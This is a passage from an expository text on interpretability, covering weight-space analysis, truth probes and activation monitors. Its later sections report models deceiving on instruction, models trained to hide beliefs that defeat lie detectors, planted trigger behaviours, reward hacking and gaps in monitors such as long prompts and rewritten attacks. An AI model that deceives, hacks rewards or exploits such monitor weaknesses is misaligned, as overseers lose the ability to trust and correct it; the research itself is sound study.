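A language model's final matrix contains a vector for each word in its vocabulary. As the logit lens does for hidden vectors, we can use these word vectors to score any vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this idea from the output vectors of neurons to all the weights of GPT-2. The basic procedure has three steps:

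1. Take a weight vector with as many coordinates as the residual stream, such as the vector that a neuron adds when it fires.
2. Compute its dot product with the vector of every word in the vocabulary.
3. Sort the words by score and read the top of the list.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three words, "large" (2, 1), "small" (−2, 1) and "tax" (0, −2). A layer has two neurons. For each unit of activation, the first adds (3, −0.8) to the stream and the second adds (4, 0.6). The first neuron's score for "large" is 3 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 5.2, and its scores for "small" and "tax" are −6.8 and 1.6. The second neuron's scores for the three words are 8.6, −7.4 and −1.2, so "large" scores highest for both neurons.

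Weights that read from the residual stream are compared with the words' input embeddings instead. The dot product estimates how strongly each word would activate the neuron. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings. An attention head reads from one token and writes to another, so its value and output matrices together give a table with a score for every pair of words. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, and Dar and colleagues read only the 50 highest-scoring pairs.

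Rotating the residual stream's axes doesn't affect these scores, because the weight vectors and the word vectors rotate together. This lets researchers compare separately trained models. Dar and colleagues took two BERT models trained from different random seeds and tried to match their layers by how strongly their weight vectors correlated. With the raw weights, the matching looked random. After they multiplied each model's weights by its own word embeddings, layers tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model. This is better evidence than a readable list of words, because it doesn't rely on a person to name what the vectors mean.

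It's less clear how many weight vectors have readable lists. Dar and colleagues picked a few of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium and found word pairs related by gender, geography, spelling and other patterns. They also compared the words each neuron responds to with the words it promotes. In about 5 per cent of neurons, the two lists of 100 words had at least 15 in common. The paper's examples, on topics like months and organs, came from these neurons. Two random lists would share 0.2 words on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlaps. The other 95 per cent may still have meanings, because a neuron can respond to one thing and promote another.

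Dar and colleagues then ran the model on 60 film reviews. The top words for a layer's most active weight vectors overlapped more with the top words for that layer's output than with those for a randomly chosen hidden vector. The readouts therefore have some connection with what the model computes.

### Singular vectors of a weight matrix

A single weight vector isn't always a sensible unit to interpret. In an attention head, no nonlinear operation comes between the value matrix and the output matrix, so their individual columns are as arbitrary as the factors of a film recommender. Dar and colleagues also read these columns as lists of words.

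The product of the two matrices doesn't have this problem. We can break it up with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ.

Each part takes the dot product of its input with **v**ᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along **u**ᵢ. The **v**ᵢ are all at right angles to each other, and so are the **u**ᵢ. According to *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026), Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported in 2022 that the word lists for such directions often form recognisable clusters and that researchers can use the directions to edit a model.

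In the three-word example, the neurons' output vectors are the columns of W. The first part of the decomposition of W reads along (0.6, 0.8), has a singular value of 5 and writes along (1, 0). The second reads along (−0.8, 0.6), has a singular value of 1 and writes along (0, 1). The first two rows of the table show the word scores for these two writing directions.

| Writing direction | "large" | "small" | "tax" |
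|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 2.12 | −1.41 |

The first direction separates "large" from "small", and the second separates both from "tax". Reversing the signs of **u**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so both ends of a list matter. If the two singular values were equal, we could also rotate both pairs of directions by 45 degrees without changing the matrix. The writing directions would then be the ones in the last two rows, and we would probably label them "large" and "small" instead. If two singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can still rotate their directions by a large angle.

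A large singular value means that a matrix can have a strong effect along a direction, but it may not usually do so. If the two neurons have activations of −1.54 and 1.28, which is possible with gated neurons, the layer writes 0.5 along the first direction and 2 along the second, even though the first has a singular value five times as large. Reading only the top few directions can therefore miss important ones. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices, and finds signs of learning among the smallest values as well as the largest. Where the values differ from the random pattern, the corresponding singular vectors also overlap considerably with the main directions in the activations.

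Word lists also don't account for later layers. Manvi and Tajreen measured how much this matters in Gemma 2 2B. They took writing directions from blocks of the weight matrices and computed each direction's word scores. They then added each direction to the residual stream while the model processed up to eight short texts, and measured how the next-word scores changed.

For the feed-forward layers, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 in the layers numbered 9 to 12, and reached 0.91 in the last layer, after which almost nothing can alter the result. A word list from an early feed-forward layer is thus a poor guide to its effect on the output, even if the list looks coherent. The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for the later layers, but it requires running the model on prompts. *Beyond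 Components* (2025) also uses inputs, masking singular directions to find out what each one does, as does *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which measures how much each one contributes to GPT-2's predictions.

Image models have no output vocabulary, but CLIP places images and texts in one shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) used that space to describe the singular vectors of attention heads in CLIP's image network without showing it any images. Matching a vector only to its nearest text can mislead, because a vector for "a red apple" might match only "red" or only "apple". They therefore approximated each vector as a sum of a few text embeddings with positive weights. The texts for one vector included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

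These descriptions are coherent partly because the algorithm that picks the texts favours ones similar to those it has already picked. The method also still depends on a choice of data, since it can only use texts on the researchers' list. Gentile and colleagues' edits to CLIP are better evidence. Strengthening or weakening particular singular vectors made the model rely less on misleading cues and improved its performance on some tasks, without further training.

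### Splitting the weights into components

A singular value decomposition can't give more directions than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can't separate all the features of a layer that uses superposition. Parameter decomposition removes this limit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of components,

W ≈ Σ **u**ᶜ**v**ᶜᵀ,

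which need not be at right angles and can outnumber the rows and columns. Many different sets of components add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose between them. It looks for components that the model can do without most of the time.

A second network estimates, for each token, how important each component is on a scale from 0 to 1. If a component's importance is 0, removing all or part of it should leave the model's prediction unchanged. During training, the algorithm multiplies every component by a number between its importance and 1. Some of these numbers are random, and others come from a search for the values that change the predictions most. The algorithm penalises both the difference from the original model's predictions and the total importance.

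Varying the components separately matters because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one component raises the score for "large" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Varying components separately also makes the algorithm less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow copies, because if it labeled most of the copies unimportant, switching them back on would make the layer's output too large.

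Two earlier versions of the method appeared in 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how such methods can recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms spread over several neurons, use overlapping directions or need more than one dimension. In 2026 they decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Of the 38,912 components, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

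Many components had clear roles. One in an attention layer responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A pair of components, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, made several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing most others made little difference. Studying the heads one by one would have revealed only pieces of this mechanism. But some components seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

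The decomposition only approximates the model. Keeping just the components with some importance at each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Rare combinations of the supposedly unimportant components can also severely distort the model's predictions. A search for the most harmful multipliers for these components produced a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable.

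Meaning is harder to read from the weights of larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) link each component to one feature of a sparse encoder and switch the component on only when that feature is active. They train the components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix instead of the model's final predictions. They also ran an intrusion test, in which a language model had to find the one passage in five that came from a different component. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

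| Model, one matrix from each | Cao and colleagues' components | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the layers' matrices together, so tests on single matrices may not show their method at its best. The components in Cao and colleagues' own method are linked to features found by sparse encoders. Those features often change when an encoder is trained from another seed, so the components might change too. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. In one layer, a component active on mentions of NBC, ABC and Fox fed into another active on news in general.

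Researchers can save computation by decomposing only the part of a model that handles certain inputs and leaving the rest in one large component. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, did this for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation needed to decompose the whole four-layer model. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewrote memorised sequences with very little effect on other inputs.

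In all three studies, the components are pieces of the weights, but the researchers needed text to find them. Cao and colleagues explain that one can't tell from the weights alone which of the many possible decompositions the model uses. Weights were attractive to study because they don't depend on inputs. Parameter decomposition therefore loses some of that advantage, but it provides evidence about which pieces matter.

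### Task vectors

In the second sense of weight space, the simplest direction is the difference between two models. Fine-tuning takes a trained model and trains it further for a particular purpose. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues proposed subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a task vector,

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

If two of the base model's weights are 1.0 and 0.5 and fine-tuning changes them to 1.2 and 0.4, the task vector for those weights is the difference, (0.2, −0.1). Adding half of it to the base model gives 1.1 and 0.45. Subtracting all of it gives 0.8 and 0.6, which may weaken the behaviour that fine-tuning strengthened. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) explains that scaling and combining such vectors changes a model's behaviour without retraining it.

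The subtraction makes sense because both models started from the same weights, so their axes and neurons usually still correspond. Two models trained from scratch could have the same neurons in a different order, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's would then be meaningless.

Researchers can also read task vectors in the ways already described. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When they translated the weight changes into lists of words, they often found ones like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the matrices that read from the residual stream but not in those that write to it. In CLIP, Gentile and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changed the strength of existing directions instead of creating new ones. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the top singular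 vectors of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and checks whether the model's activations line up with them as it runs, so researchers can monitor for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced without knowing in advance what it is.

A large change in a model's weights is not necessarily what changed its behaviour. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares a medical model with its base model and finds broad changes across many layers. The study uses the size of these changes only to choose which parts to test by experiment. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning changed only a small set of weights, so how widespread the changes are may depend on the model and the task.

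### A space of 65,000 face models

A task vector gives one direction between two models. With thousands of fine-tuned models, researchers can look for directions that match properties of what the models learned. Dravid and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, did this with image generators. They started from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "male" or "chubby", and used a separate model to generate ten pictures of the person in each photograph. They then fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of a Stable Diffusion model, each on one set of pictures, so that each copy learned to draw one person.

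To keep the models small, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Here B was a single column and A a single row. Joining the entries of B and A from all the fine-tuned layers gave a list of about 100,000 numbers for each model. The list isn't unique, because doubling B and halving A gives the same update. The method therefore works only if most training runs divide the update between B and A in a similar way.

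Dravid and colleagues reduced the lists to their 1,000 largest principal components and trained a linear classifier for each label. This is an ordinary probe, except that each example is a whole model. If **n** is the direction the classifier finds, then

θ(edited) = θ + α**n**

gives a new model that draws the same person with, for example, narrower eyes, in every picture it makes. Leaving out the smallest components also removes the low-variance axes that misled unpenalised probes for birth years.

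They tested the directions on 100 people whose models they had kept out of the training data. This required removing about 1,000 models, because some people appeared in several photographs. They compared their edits with asking for the change in the prompt and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a weight update for an attribute from contrasting prompts. A face-recognition network measured how similar the person looked before and after each edit.

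| Edit | Prompt | Concept Sliders | Weight direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

An edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score on this test, so the results need to be read with those of a second test, which used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched a description of the edit. The weight directions scored highest for gender (4.13, against 3.50 for Concept Sliders and 1.98 for prompts) and for narrow eyes. For "chubby" they were about level with Concept Sliders (2.16 against 2.21). The weight directions therefore preserved the person better without making weaker edits. A third test measured how much the rest of the picture changed. The weight directions were best on two of the three edits and almost level with prompts on gender. In a survey of 25 people, participants preferred the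 weight directions to Concept Sliders 72 per cent of the time and to prompts 87 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than a good probe score, because moving a model along the direction changed the images it generated. But the directions also reflect correlations in the photographs. Bearded people in them tend to be male, so the beard and male directions overlapped. The overlap fell as the researchers added more models, and they expect larger and more varied sets to reduce such problems further.

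Dravid and colleagues repeated the method with 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. Their pictures show a golden retriever growing larger and a van turning into a sports car. These pictures are the main evidence for the dog breeds, because with only 120 dog models, a linear classifier that used every component could separate almost any two groups of breeds.

### Learning from populations of models

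Other researchers treat trained models as data. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes work that predicts a model's properties from its weights. It also describes work by Schürholt and colleagues, who learned embeddings of whole populations of models and later used them to generate new weights that worked well. Some of these methods are designed to give the same result when only the order of a model's neurons changes. Otherwise, two models that compute the same function could be mapped to distant points. Drag-and-Drop LLMs, a 2025 method, turns a task's prompts directly into a weight update for that task.

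*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, on many weight differences so that it can describe them in words. Each difference makes a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The adapter learned to name the hidden topic without being given the phrase. Adapters trained only on the simplest kind of LoRA update also accurately described more complex updates, including changes to all of a model's weights.

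Reading the weights has an advantage over testing a model on chosen prompts, which is unlikely to turn up the secret phrase. But the researchers planted all these behaviours themselves, in both the training and test models. A behaviour that arose by accident during ordinary training might leave a different kind of trace in the weights.

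## Whether a dimension keeps its meaning on new data and in use

Most tests of probes have the same weakness as the test with planted topics, because the test examples closely resemble the training examples. Splitting the data at random reveals whether a probe has memorised individual examples. But the training and test sets still contain the same topics, sentence patterns and accidental differences between the categories, so a probe that relies on any of these will pass.

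Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, generalising from examples and choosing the best explanation, respectively. On held-out problems, a linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning 100 per cent of the time. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own style, and one benchmark offered two answers per question instead of four, so the probe could have recognised the benchmark rather than the type of reasoning. A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because the format does predict the label.

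Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations everything that a regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3. But benchmark and type of reasoning coincide exactly in this dataset, so subtracting one also subtracts the other, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format, and the perfect score doesn't show whether the model represents types of reasoning. A better dataset would put all three types of reasoning in the same format.

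A transfer test trains the probe on one set of examples and tests it on another that differs in a known way.

| What changes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." | "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." |
| Wording | "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." | "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan." |
| Language | Statements in English | The same statements in French |
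| Prompt format | Single statements | Answers in a conversation |
| Model | Activations from one model | Activations from a fine-tuned version of it |

The last kind of test needs related models, unless someone first finds a map between the two models' spaces.

### Truth across topics

Truth is convenient for such tests because one can write true and false statements about anything. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions, combinations with "and" and "or", and three messier collections from earlier work. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop, where information about the whole statement seemed to collect.

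Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations in the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter version. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so the high accuracy on translations is much stronger evidence that a dimension keeps its meaning than a high score on held-out comparisons would be.

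The probes might instead have picked up how probable a statement is as text. For Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the 70-billion-parameter model's log probability. Negation reverses the correlation (−0.89), because "France" is still the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes worked on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probability alone therefore can't explain how well the truth probes transferred. Shifting activations along the truth directions also changed the models' "true" or "false" answers.

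Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that a direction for "commonly believed" would pass the same tests, because all the statements in their main datasets are uncontroversial. They also centred the data by subtracting the average activation, which hides any shift in the threshold between true and false. A monitor that classifies one statement at a time needs a threshold before the average activation of future statements is available.

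Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, recognising whether the text so far is true or false helps to predict what follows. In a one-layer transformer trained on such data, the network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

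### Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark's plots show how this can happen. In the early layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up.

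In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that two directions are involved. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the model as

**h** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P,

where **μ** is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction **t**_G is the general truth direction. The other, **t**_P, reverses under negation. For statements about cities, τ*p* is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

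Suppose **μ** is zero, **t**_G is (1, 0) and **t**_P is (0, 2). A probe trained on affirmative statements by taking the difference between the averages points along (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score from the affirmative probe | Score along **t**_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Poland (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Tokyo is not in Poland (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
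| Tokyo is not in Japan (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe is perfect on affirmative statements and wrong on every negated one. In general, the arrow from false to true is proportional to **t**_G + **t**_P for affirmative statements and to **t**_G − **t**_P for negated ones. The dot product of these two vectors is

(**t**_G + **t**_P)·(**t**_G − **t**_P) = ‖**t**_G‖² − ‖**t**_P‖².

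So the arrows point in broadly opposite directions if **t**_P is longer, are at right angles if the lengths are equal, and point in broadly the same direction if **t**_G is longer. The sequence Marks and Tegmark saw would occur if **t**_G started much shorter than **t**_P and grew longer than it in later layers.

Adding the two arrows cancels **t**_P, which explains why training on statements together with their negations helps. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities improved transfer mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. Bürger and colleagues' probe finds one direction for truth and another that separates affirmative from negated statements, then classifies each statement by its projections onto both. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this probe step by step.

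Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that failures on negation are mainly caused by the probe. They trained four simple kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on those statements' negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, the choice of probe hardly mattered.

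"Success" meant only an AUC above 0.5. A useless probe would pass that test on about three topics out of six, so the count of four is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between none and six is more convincing, and it fits the idea that **t**_G grows relative to **t**_P in more capable models. Bao and colleagues also trained the probes on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their AUC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction by themselves.

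### Instructions to answer falsely

A truth probe would be most useful if it still worked when a model gave deliberately false answers. Long and colleagues told seven models to judge statements either truthfully or deceptively. The table gives the share of affirmative statements that each of four models judged correctly.

| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 10% |
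| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 92% |

Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow the deceptive instruction, although Mistral 7B hardly did. They examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which mostly complied. For each instruction, they trained probes to predict the model's answer rather than the truth. The probes predicted the answer well under every instruction, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

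They infer that the factual information survives and that later layers switch the answer. The probes can't establish this, because if a model always reverses the truth, a probe for its answer is also a probe for the truth with the sign changed. A better test would apply a probe trained under the truthful instruction to activations from the deceptive one. The probe would still sort the statements correctly if it had learned a truth direction, but would sort them backwards if it had learned a direction for the answer the model is about to give.

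Long and colleagues also compared the average activations of sparse autoencoder features. In Llama, the deceptive instruction changed them sharply around layers 10 to 15, while a truthful and a neutral instruction gave averages similar to each other. Some of this change may come from the wording, because only the deceptive prompt contains words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

Detecting lies is harder than detecting false statements, since a model may say something false by mistake. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses replies written in advance, so it tests whether a probe can detect false text in a conversation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gets something wrong that it otherwise gets right. Its design includes a test of transfer from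 that kind of lie to other kinds.

The hardest of these tests changes the model itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. When prompts induced the lies, all four tended to do better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite, both probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge remained fairly good, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to confirm what they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

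### Probes as monitors

Companies also use probes to detect harmful requests, which doesn't require finding out what a model believes. A probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, trained and tested on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work led Google DeepMind to deploy such probes in Gemini.

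They chose test sets that each differed in some way from the training and validation sets, rather than splitting the data at random. For instance, they set the alarm thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding prompts. The largest difference was in length. They trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

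The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w**·**h**ⱼ + *b*.

Averaging a probe's token scores gives a short harmful passage almost no weight in a very long prompt. Taking the highest token score avoids that problem but can cause false alarms, because at least one harmless token in a prompt of 900,000 will probably score high. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but raised an alarm on 44 per cent of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average of the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

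The table compares three probes with three Gemini models that read the prompt as text and classify it.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
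| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did very well on short prompts but failed on long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have missed the problem. The activations still contained the needed information, because the selected probe did better on long prompts using the same kind of activations, and it too was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the selected probe but cost 22 times as much. Such changes in the input can also hurt text-based classifiers, as the Flash Lite result shows.

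The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity and Flash flagged 14.1 per cent, both much higher rates than for ordinary prompts. The probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to recognise, and Flash missed 21 per cent.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 100 prompts in a million were attacks, the selected probe, with its error rates on short prompts, would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they combine the errors into one score.

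On that measure, Flash had an error of 2.04 per cent, Pro 2.21, the selected probe 2.64 and Flash Lite 3.71. One variant of the probe had an error of 2.50 per cent, higher than Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models. The stronger argument for probes is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was also slightly lower, although the uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap.

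The compute needed for text-based monitoring is also falling. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Anthropic's Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it replies. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the judgement requires only a short instruction and a few more tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they can't be compared directly with the Gemini results, which use labelled attacks.

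Companies also want to monitor how their models behave. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. In December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic now considers monitoring activations more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who reads only the text may therefore miss more of what leads to a model's actions.

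Cooney's results make it uncertain whether probes can fill this gap. The probes did worst on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and even those models' beliefs could be read in their written reasoning. A probe would be most useful on a model whose writing doesn't show its beliefs, but it would also be hardest to test there, because researchers would need some other way to find out what the model believes.
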